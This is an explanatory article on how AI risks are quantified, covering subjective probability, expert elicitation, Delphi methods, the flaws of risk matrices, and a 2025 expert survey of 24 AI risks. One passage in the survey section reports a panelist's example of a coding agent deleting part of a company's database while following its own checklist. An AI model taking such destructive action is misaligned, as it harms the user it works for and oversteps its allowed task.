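# Subjective Probability Estimates in AI Risk Assessment

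## What an expert risk table records

In AI risk assessment, a subjective probability estimate is a number from 0 to 1, often written as a percentage, that represents how strongly a person expects some harmful event, given what that person knows. Assessors rely on these estimates because the record of past harm is short, and they can't count AI catastrophes the way an insurer counts house fires. Governments, companies and researchers therefore ask specialists how likely and how bad various outcomes would be, and put the answers in a table. Others use the table to decide which risks deserve attention and money.

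### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition that much of this work still follows. They split a risk analysis into three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it does? The answers form a triplet of scenario *s*, probability *p* and damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

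R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Engineers often reduce this set to one number, the expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that the expected loss of a single scenario is its probability times its damage, and that the products are added up when there are several scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick found "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected loss as the certainty of 1,000 deaths, but hardly anyone would plan for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for each amount of damage, the probability of at least that much.

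They also added a final row for "other" scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. Critics of reactor studies had complained that any list of accidents is incomplete. Estimating the probability of unknown scenarios is uncomfortable, but leaving the row out amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

### One row of a table

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. One of their results, laid out as a row, looks like this:

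| Event | Time horizon | Assumed policies | Likelihood | Severity | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Business as usual, with no additional AI-specific safeguards | 21.5% for catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) | Mean of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 | Specialists who declared expertise in this risk (120 of the 272) |

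The 21.5% likelihood is hard to interpret without the other cells in the row. "Catastrophic" can mean more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, or an outcome such as a global collapse of democracy, so the figure is not the chance of a million deaths alone. The estimate also depends on the policies assumed. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks, their figure fell to 12%.

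The confidence interval, 16.9 to 26.4, indicates roughly how far the panel's average might move if one drew another panel of similar people. Individual experts can disagree far more widely than that, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The 21.5% measures a rater's confidence, since the years 2025 to 2030 will happen only once and can't yield a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which measures a person's state of knowledge. They defined the probability scale with an imagined basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone about to draw one blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 632 or less, and they called that confidence 0.632. A rater who gives 21.5% to a catastrophe is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 215 or less.

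Betting odds can also express a subjective probability. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone whose probability is 21.5% should be willing to buy the ticket for less than $21.50 and sell it for more. At exactly $21.50 the bet is fair, with odds of about 3.65 to 1 against the event. For a real catastrophe the bet is only a thought experiment, since the winner may have no way to collect, but it pushes people to ask whether they mean the number they gave.

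These probabilities are subjective in that they depend on what the rater knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with exactly the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. Members of a real panel never have exactly the same evidence, so the 21.5% is an average of different beliefs and may not match what any member believed.

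When events happen often, one can check a rater's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. If it rained on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. The same check can be done at 10%, 50% and other levels. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that flood modelers can similarly test their models against flood records. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe, however, haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented.

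Waiting until 2030 won't show much about which estimates were accurate. If a catastrophe has occurred by then, the expert who said 50% will look better than the expert who said 5%, but a single outcome is compatible with both numbers. Some quantities never resolve to a known value. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives the example of the chance that an attacker with specified abilities succeeds against a defended target. One break-in is compatible with a wide range of underlying success rates. Researchers usually respond by testing the raters on similar questions with known answers. This seems worth doing, though skill at predicting ordinary security incidents may not carry over to disasters without precedent. Saeri and colleagues therefore present their figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

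### Chance and ignorance

A single probability also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance in the system itself, and epistemic uncertainty is due to lack of knowledge. For example, 50% is a sensible probability of heads on the next toss both for an ordinary coin that has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. But a forecaster can be nearly certain that about half of the ordinary coin's next 10,000 tosses will be heads, while for the bent coin much of the range from 0 to 1 is plausible.

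Kaplan and Garrick proposed to report this spread as a probability curve over the unknown frequency. If φ is the frequency of heads and p(φ) the curve, the probability of heads on the next toss is the curve's mean:

P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

A table that prints only the single number leaves out the difference between the two coins, because readers can't reconstruct the curve from that number, though they could calculate the number from the curve.

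More knowledge reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves chance where it was. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, describe a simple way to show ignorance, which is to give an interval. Instead of a 40% chance that a model produces inaccurate information, an assessor might give 25% to 50%: at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as one head in one flip. They also want assessors to label the knowledge behind the number as strong, moderate or weak. (Another approach puts measures called belief and plausibility beside the probability.)

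Epistemic uncertainty is large for advanced AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) trace it to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models' internal parameters, and the way the models are made. Developers train them on data instead of assembling them from designed parts, so they have no complete blueprint to reason from.

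### From reactors to expert panels

The methods for collecting such beliefs draw heavily on nuclear safety analysis. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of catastrophic reactor accidents by breaking them into smaller events. Its analysts used fault trees, which work backward from a failure such as core damage to the combinations of faults and human errors that could produce it. They also used event trees, which work forward from an initial mishap and branch wherever a safety system could succeed or fail.

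A review committee criticized the study in 1978. According to Kaplan and Garrick, the main criticism concerned the uncertainty of its risk curves. The NRC tried again with NUREG-1150, published as *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), which covered five American nuclear plants. According to the conference paper *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the project had a formal process for eliciting and documenting expert judgment, and included the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study had lacked. In *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, Hora and Iman (1989) list the project's principles, which include choosing diverse experts, training them against bias and documenting the process completely. Lorenz and Fritz report that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over multiple years.

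Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting numerical judgments and reasons from experts. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) sets out ten steps, including planning, documentation and peer review.

The organizers begin by defining the event. NRC staff said a common problem in past projects was that experts understood the question differently. A decent test of the definition is whether two people looking back after the deadline would agree on whether the event had happened.

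The next step is to choose the experts. The NRC wants a panel that reflects the range of views in the technical community, with members who speak for themselves and not for their employers. In AI the pool is small because few people know both how AI systems work and a field such as biological weapons. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute. These are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, but the participants left open whether they could judge such technical questions.

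The organizers then give the experts the relevant evidence and train them to express beliefs as probabilities. Training also covers the common biases:

- Anchoring is the pull of a number one has already seen: an expert who reads "10%" in the briefing answers 8%, and would have said 1% without it.
- Availability is the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind: after a widely reported system failure, an expert rates similar failures as more probable than the evidence warrants.
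- Overconfidence shows up as ranges that are too narrow: an expert is "90% sure" of each of ten ranges, and only five contain the true value.

Touzet and colleagues recommend formal protocols, calibration training and diverse panels, so that individual biases average out. But averaging does not remove a bias that all the experts share, and specialists in one field tend to read the same news, which can give them the same biases.

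Each expert answers alone, giving a best guess, a range, and written reasons. A point estimate, a single number without a range or distribution, would hide how unsure the expert is. Saeri and colleagues captured this uncertainty differently, by having each expert divide 100 points among five levels of harm, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the survey's charts. The organizers then show the panel its answers and reasons, and the experts may revise.

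Finally, the table records the aggregation rule, which combines many estimates into one. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five people give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Defensible summaries of their estimates include the mean (17.6%), the median (5%) and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product, about 6.5%).

The NRC prefers collecting data to eliciting expert judgment where possible. Elicitation organizes existing knowledge without adding to it.

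### Delphi and IDEA

The best-known protocol is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and arguments, the experts revise, and the cycle repeats, often for three rounds. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's answer from counting for more than a junior colleague's. The rounds also clear up disagreements that arose only because experts read a definition differently. But people may drift toward the group's average simply because it is the average, so a narrower spread of estimates doesn't prove that they learned anything.

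The IDEA protocol is a variant of Delphi named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first investigates the question and makes a private estimate, typically with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then discusses the differences with a facilitator, in person or online. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically, so the group doesn't have to reach consensus. Unlike in a classic Delphi study, the experts can question each other directly, but they are less protected from the influence of loud or senior colleagues.

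### Why level numbers resist arithmetic

The severity cell in the sample row, 3.49 out of 5, needs more careful interpretation than the likelihood cell. Probabilities, deaths and dollars are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero and equal units, so 20% is twice 10%. Severity levels form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. In Saeri and colleagues' scale, level 2 ("minor") involves no deaths, level 3 ("substantial") 1 to 99, level 4 ("severe") up to a million, and level 5 ("catastrophic") more than a million. Moving from level 2 to level 3 therefore adds at most 99 deaths, while moving from level 3 to level 4 can add nearly a million.

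Averaging the level numbers treats the steps between levels as equal. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives an "expected severity" of 2.55. The arithmetic is correct, but it's hard to say what 2.55 measures.

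Two risks can have the same score but very different expected death tolls. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, as does a risk with even odds of "negligible" and "catastrophic" harm, but the first kills at most 99 people while the second has an expected toll above 500,000. The ranking of risks can also depend on the numbers assigned to the labels. A certain "severe" harm scores 4 and ranks above an even split between "minor" and "catastrophic", which scores 3.5. If "catastrophic" is renumbered as 10, which keeps the labels in the same order, the split scores 6 and ranks higher.

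In the survey, competitive dynamics, the risk that a race between AI developers leads to unsafe systems, has the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities, 3.49. But the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of catastrophe and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. Readers can see this difference because the experts spread their points over all five severity levels. A risk matrix, the grid that turns one likelihood level and one severity level into a rating, usually keeps no such distribution, and both of its scales may be ordinal.

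## The risk matrix in a military standard and the oil industry

Safety engineers used risk matrices for decades before anyone applied them to AI. One of the best-known examples is in Military Standard 882C, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), which described how contractors should find and reduce hazards in new weapons and facilities. *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) replaced it, but critics still use the 1993 matrices to explain the method's flaws.

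### How the 882C grid works

An engineer first rates a hazard's severity by the worst credible mishap it could cause:

- Catastrophic: death, loss of the system, or severe environmental damage.
- Critical: severe injury or illness, or major damage to the system or the environment.
- Marginal: minor injury, illness or damage.
- Negligible: anything less than that.

The engineer then picks one of five probability levels and looks up the cell where the two ratings meet. The standard contains several example grids. The one below applied by default when a contract cited the standard without further detail.

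| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (above 1 in 10) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
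| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

A brake fault that could kill a driver and has a probability of 1 in 200 is rated catastrophic and occasional, so the risk is unacceptable. If a redesign cuts the probability to 1 in 2,000, the fault becomes remote and the risk merely undesirable, and the office buying the vehicle must decide whether to accept it. A further cut to 1 in 900,000 would make the fault 450 times less likely but leave the rating unchanged, because the "remote" band is so wide.

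The probabilities also need a unit, which the grid doesn't specify. The Department of Defense allowed engineers to count occurrences per unit of time, per event, per item or in other ways. A fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight will probably occur on an aircraft that flies 5,000 times, so it is much more likely than a fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance over the aircraft's whole life.

Another of the standard's grids rates each cell high, medium or low, and the rating determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. A third grid numbers its cells from 1 to 20, in an order that the Department of Defense effectively acknowledged was somewhat arbitrary. The department gave each cell its own number to avoid the common shortcut of multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score. Multiplication can give a rare, severe hazard the same score as a frequent, mild one, since 2 × 6 and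 3 × 4 both equal 12.

### Two fuel leaks

The risk analyst Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, set off much of the modern criticism. One of his examples compares two fuel leaks, and Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, worked it through on an 882C grid. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour. The other spills ten pounds once a week. With 16 ounces to the pound, the small spills add up to

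1 oz × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 oz = 52.5 pounds a week,

more than five times as much as the large one. Both leaks arguably count as frequent. But a one-ounce spill is negligible, while a ten-pound spill is marginal or even critical. On the grid above, the leak that loses 52.5 pounds a week is acceptable with review and the leak that loses 10 pounds is unacceptable. (Krisper used the high-medium-low grid, where the ratings are medium and high.)

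The error occurs because the "frequent" level has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week are rated the same as one. Severity refers to a single spill, so the rating does not include the total.

The example assumes that harm is proportional to the amount of fuel spilled. Ten pounds spilled at once might catch fire or reach a stream, in which case the grid's order could be right. An engineer could also rate the small leak as one continuing hazard that releases 52.5 pounds a week. The rating therefore depends on how someone chose to divide the leak into events, which the finished matrix doesn't show.

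### Cox's results

Cox's general results come from comparing matrix ratings with a numerical measure of risk, the probability of a hazard times its loss. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, explains much of the reasoning. The simplest case is a grid of two rows and two columns, with probability and loss each scaled from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A hazard gets a low rating if both values are in the lower half, a high rating if both are in the upper half, and a medium rating otherwise.

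The matrix has poor resolution. It can't rank two hazards with the same rating, and it often can't reliably rank hazards with different ratings, because the products of probability and loss overlap. They run from 0 to 0.25 in the low cell, from 0 to 0.5 in the medium cells and from 0.25 to 1 in the high cell, so only a low hazard and a high hazard can be ranked reliably. If hazards are spread evenly over the square, with probability and loss independent, the chance that a random pair has one hazard in each of those two cells is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

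**Range compression.** Very different risks can get the same rating. In the small grid, products of 0.001 and 0.24 are both low.

A risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. A hazard with probability 0.45 and loss 0.45 is rated low, although the product of its probability and loss is about 0.20. A hazard with probability 0.05 and loss 0.95 is rated medium, although its product is only about 0.05. These errors occur because hazards with equal products lie on a downward-sloping curve, which a grid of rectangular cells can't follow. Finer cells make the errors smaller but don't eliminate them.

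**Worse-than-random choices.** The most alarming result concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Suppose that all the hazards lie on the line where probability equals 0.75 minus loss:

| Loss | Probability | Matrix rating | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

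Every medium hazard on this line has a product below 0.125, and every low hazard has one above it. A manager who always treats medium hazards before low ones will choose wrongly every time, whereas tossing a coin would give the right choice half the time. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this kind of pattern in many if not most uses of matrices, because people have already worked hard to make the most serious hazards rare.

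The one-in-eight figure depends on hazards being spread evenly, which real ones rarely are. Reversals require only that some hazards fall in the wrong corners of their cells. Whether choices are worse than random depends on where the hazards lie relative to the cell boundaries, which someone using a matrix for lack of data won't know. A negative correlation between probability and loss is not enough. If probability equals 1.2 minus loss, for instance, the same grid correctly ranks every high hazard above every medium one.

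All four results also depend on expected loss being the correct measure. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to it might justify ranking a rare disaster first, but it can't justify the top row of the table, where a mild hazard ranks above others with more than twice its expected loss.

Cox also argued that, for a matrix to avoid the worst mistakes, every hazard in a red cell (the top rating) must at least have a larger expected loss than every hazard in a green cell (the bottom rating). A red cell therefore cannot share an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal risk would cross that edge, and some hazards in the green cell would have a larger expected loss than some in the red. Red cells also cannot be in the lowest row or column, because those cells reach down to a probability or loss of zero.

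He also requires that small increases not take a hazard straight from green to red, and that equal risks share a color as far as possible. Only one color scheme for a three-by-three grid meets his conditions: green along the whole bottom row and left column, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere. If the three likelihood bands are equally wide, a 30% chance of the worst outcome on the scale is colored green, which is troubling for anyone worried about unlikely catastrophes.

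### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues examined whether these problems occur with real hazards. They chose infections from tainted blood because Canadian health agencies had estimated how often donors carried them. Their data covered 12 hazards from 1987 to 1996. The estimates ranged from about one donor in a million for HIV to nine in ten for the Epstein-Barr virus. They gave each infection a severity value between 10 and 100,000, using criteria adapted from Britain's National Health Service, and placed it on a matrix with logarithmic scales, where each band is ten times the one before.

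Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation, −0.81, a condition under which risk matrices can perform poorly. The matrix did show range compression, with the products of frequency and severity in the "low" category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. But it reversed no rankings between categories. The Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a product of 90, well above anything rated low.

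Vatanpour and colleagues had to invent hazards to get a reversal. They fitted a curve to the 12 infections and generated four more points from it. Two of these fell in the medium category, although their products of 0.21 and 0.5 were lower than the product of 3 for a real virus rated low. This confirms little more than that a reversal could happen with hazards broadly like these, because there were only 12 infections, the severity values were judgments, and the invented hazards came from the edges of the curve's prediction interval. The researchers themselves concluded that the problem had limited practical scope in their data.

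### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, looked at how the oil industry uses risk matrices. They searched OnePetro, a library of petroleum engineering papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and got 527 results, 407 of them from 2000 or later. Of these, 68 both promoted matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30.

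All 30 broke at least one of Cox's design rules. The same label also meant different things in different papers. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. Six papers gave enough detail to check whether raters avoided the ends of the scale, and 83% of the probability scores in those six fell in the middle levels. Raters may have been reluctant to use extreme scores, although the hazards could also have been moderately likely.

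The sample consists of papers by people who recommended matrices, so it is good evidence of what advocates consider sound practice. It can't show that companies using matrices had more accidents or wasted more money than companies that didn't use them. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, either.

Their most striking results come from a drilling example adapted from one industry paper. The three possible outcomes are a severe loss of drilling fluid, trouble controlling the well, and a blowout. The matrix has six levels on each axis, and the risk score is the product of the two level numbers. Most of the 30 papers gave the worst level the highest number, but five made 1 the worst level, so the lowest product marked the greatest risk.

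| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid loss | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranked 1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (ranked 2nd) | $1.2 million |
| Well-control trouble | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (ranked 2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (ranked 3rd) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (ranked 3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (ranked 1st) | $2.5 million |

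Nothing about the well has changed, yet the blowout has moved from last place to first. The algebra explains why. If *a* and *b* are the two level numbers, counting from the other end turns them into 7 − *a* and 7 − *b*, and their product is

(7 − a)(7 − b) = 49 − 7(a + b) + ab.

The new score depends on the sum of the levels as well as their product, so it can rank the outcomes differently. Adding the level numbers would avoid this problem, since reversing both scales reverses the order of the sums.

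Thomas and colleagues then varied the category limits. They kept the lowest probability band at 1% or less and made each later limit *n* times the one before. With 6 as the worst level and *n* at 2.15, well-control trouble ranked first. Raising *n* to 2.20 moved the relevant limit from 9.9% to 10.6%, and well-control trouble fell to last, behind a tie between severe fluid loss and the blowout. Raising *n* to 2.25 moved another limit from 4.8% to 5.1%, which put severe fluid loss first, well-control trouble second and the blowout third. Few people would notice the difference between these scales. The ranking held steady when the team varied the loss categories with 6 as the worst level, but in the other three arrangements it depended on *n*.

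The example also shows a problem with open-ended top categories. "Catastrophic" begins at $20 million, so a loss of that size gets the same score of 6 as BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout, which Thomas and colleagues put on the order of $50 billion.

### The same problem with AI risks

An invented example shows how easily this could happen in an AI risk register. Suppose an assessor uses five levels on each axis and multiplies them. Likelihood level 3 covers 5% to 20%, and level 4 covers 20% to 50%. Severity level 4 covers losses of $1 billion to $100 billion. The assessor compares a wave of AI-aided fraud with the failure of AI software that runs a power grid:

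| Risk | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided fraud | 45% | $1.2 billion | 4 × 4 = 16 | $0.54 billion |
| Power grid failure | 6% | $90 billion | 3 × 4 = 12 | $5.4 billion |

The fraud scores higher, although the expected loss from the power failure is ten times larger. Splitting the wide severity band at $10 billion and calling the upper half level 5 does not fix this, because the power failure then scores 3 × 5 = 15, which is still below the fraud's 16.

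Logarithmic scales do better. If every band on both axes covers a factor of ten, and the level numbers are added instead of multiplied, the fraud is one level higher on likelihood and one level lower on severity, so the two risks tie. They tie despite a tenfold difference, but errors are now limited. As long as no band is open-ended, when two sums differ by one, the lower-rated risk can have at most ten times the expected loss of the higher-rated one, and when they differ by two or more, the order is always right. Such a matrix can reliably separate large risks from small ones if the probabilities and losses entered are about right.

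In 1993, the Department of Defense noted that engineers can't base the failure probability of a software function on historical data. For the initial assessment of software, it recommended a different grid, which combined severity with how much control the software has. The highest control category was for software that controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of intervention, and the lowest was for software that neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety-critical information. It is easier to establish whether a person can intervene than to estimate the chance of a failure nobody has seen, so the approach seems promising for AI systems that run physical equipment. It is less useful for fraud, where the software may work exactly as its user intends.

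### What defenders say

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematical criticisms but dispute their importance. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that matrices are meant for sorting a long list of risks quickly in a workshop. In his view, it hardly matters whether a risk ranks third or fourth, because anything in the top ten needs attention. He also thinks the discussion can be more useful than the rating. Talbot is a risk consultant who helped build software for making matrices, so he has an interest in defending them, but some critics partly agree with him. Thomas and colleagues concede that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, since any method that gets people talking about risks will help. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices as long as the output informs decisions but doesn't dictate them.

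Talbot's main condition is that people define the risks properly. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean a foreign spy or an employee who emails the wrong person, and no one can rate both at once. He wants each entry to name the consequence, the asset at stake, the source of the threat and the event. This is good advice, and following it would have required the fuel-leak engineer to say whether the hazard was a single spill or a week of spills.

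Talbot is less convincing when he says that independent teams will then reach similar, if not identical, rankings. Even with written definitions, people can interpret the same term very differently. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Budescu and others in which guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but participants still gave the phrase values from 43% to 99%. Adding the scores can also give the opposite priorities to multiplying them, although Talbot says the priorities would be the same. A risk with levels 1 and 5 ranks above one with levels 2 and 3 when the scores are added (6 to 5), but below it when they are multiplied (5 to 6).

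Better design addresses some of the objections to risk matrices. Reliabilityweb's *Understanding & Comparing Risk* describes a five-by-five grid with logarithmic scales on both axes and colors that follow expected loss, and notes that some industries use matrices spanning four or five orders of magnitude every day. But workshop participants have to estimate rough numbers before they can place a risk on such a grid, so they might as well record those numbers beside the color.

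Few controlled studies have examined how people read risk matrices. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2022) ran two randomized online experiments and found that a matrix did not always convey risk information better than plain text. Readers understood the matrix better when the axis labels showed that the scales were nonlinear. In later experiments, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) found preliminary evidence that color distorts choices by leading people to place extra value on a reduction that moves a risk across a color boundary. Because these experiments examined how individuals interpret a finished matrix, they don't test Talbot's claim about the value of the discussion that produced it.

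### Rating the knowledge behind a score

Even a perfectly designed grid would treat a well-supported 6% and a guess of 6% alike. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, has proposed that assessors rate the strength of knowledge beside each score. Wilson and colleagues' labels of strong, moderate and weak serve the same purpose. In the scheme that Aven developed with Roger Flage, assessors ask four questions:

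- Are the assumptions reasonable, or do they simplify heavily?
- Is there plenty of reliable, relevant data?
- Do the experts agree?
- Do people understand the process well enough for models to predict it?

Knowledge is strong if the answers are all favorable, weak if one or more are clearly unfavorable, and medium otherwise. The matrix can show this rating as a symbol or shade on each risk.

In the AI example, the fraud estimate might get a medium rating, since banks have records of earlier fraud even if the methods are changing. The power failure estimate would probably rate weak on most criteria. An official who sees "12, weak knowledge" instead of just "12" has a reason to ask for more research or extra safety margins.

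The label is another ordinal judgment, and it doesn't correct a reversed ranking. It can also mislead when experts agree because they share the same assumptions. Almost every AI catastrophe risk might be labeled "weak", and then the label would do little to distinguish them, though it would give readers a reason not to take the order of the list too seriously.

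## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues obtained the 21.5% estimate for dangerous AI capabilities from a Delphi study in which each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. A team from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the study from September to November 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

The team took its 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that act against human goals.

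### How the team chose the experts

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people from its database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and posted a public form for volunteers. Of the 826 people invited through the database and nominations, 163 completed the survey. If all 163 are among the final 272, about 109 panelists (40%) came through the form or the networks.

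The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company. A total of 214 people finished all three rounds.

Panelists named their own fields of expertise and rated severity only for risks in those fields, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This kept people from guessing about subjects they didn't know, but it also meant that a different group rated each risk. If specialists in dangerous capabilities are more pessimistic about AI in general than specialists in false information, some of the difference between the ratings for those two risks is due to who rated them. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may be especially worried about the risks they study, and that people who volunteer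 for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The team says the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. Two of the bank's employees are among the paper's 188 authors, many of whom sat on the panel.

### What each expert filled in

For each risk, the experts estimated how likely it was to cause each level of harm over the next five years. MIT FutureTech reproduces the whole scale, which has separate definitions for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten look like this:

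| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
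| 5 Catastrophic | More than a million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

The other seven are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, violations of human rights, and loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level among them. A risk can therefore reach level 5 through any of the ten kinds of harm, and readers can't tell from the 21.5% which ones the experts had in mind.

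The experts did this twice, once for business as usual and once for "pragmatic mitigations". The team described the mitigations in a single sentence because it feared that something more specific, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning they didn't know. The drawback is that one expert may have imagined mandatory safety tests and another a few voluntary pledges.

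In October and November the experts saw histograms of the group's answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of the comments. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries. Some panelists engaged with each other's arguments, as a Delphi study intends. One summary included the view that AI has no goals of its own. A panelist objected that when a coding agent deletes part of a company's database while working through its own checklist, it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's. Another panelist changed several scores after reading arguments that races between developers could lead to severe harm.

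In the later rounds, the survey software filled in each participant's earlier answers. This saved time but made keeping those answers the easiest choice, so an unchanged answer isn't strong evidence that the participant reconsidered it.

### The results

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Saeri and colleagues list the five risks with the highest mean severity:

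| Risk | Specialists | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
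| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. (The panel also rated how exposed various sectors and groups are to each risk.)

The team computed the intervals by bootstrapping. They repeatedly resampled the raters, counting some more than once and leaving others out, and recalculated the mean each time. All five intervals overlap, so the order of the list is uncertain. The interval for false information also extends below 10%, which makes the count of 18 less certain. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

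The order also depends on the measure. Ranking the risks by their estimated chance of catastrophe would replace false information in the top five with AI misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's, at about 17%.

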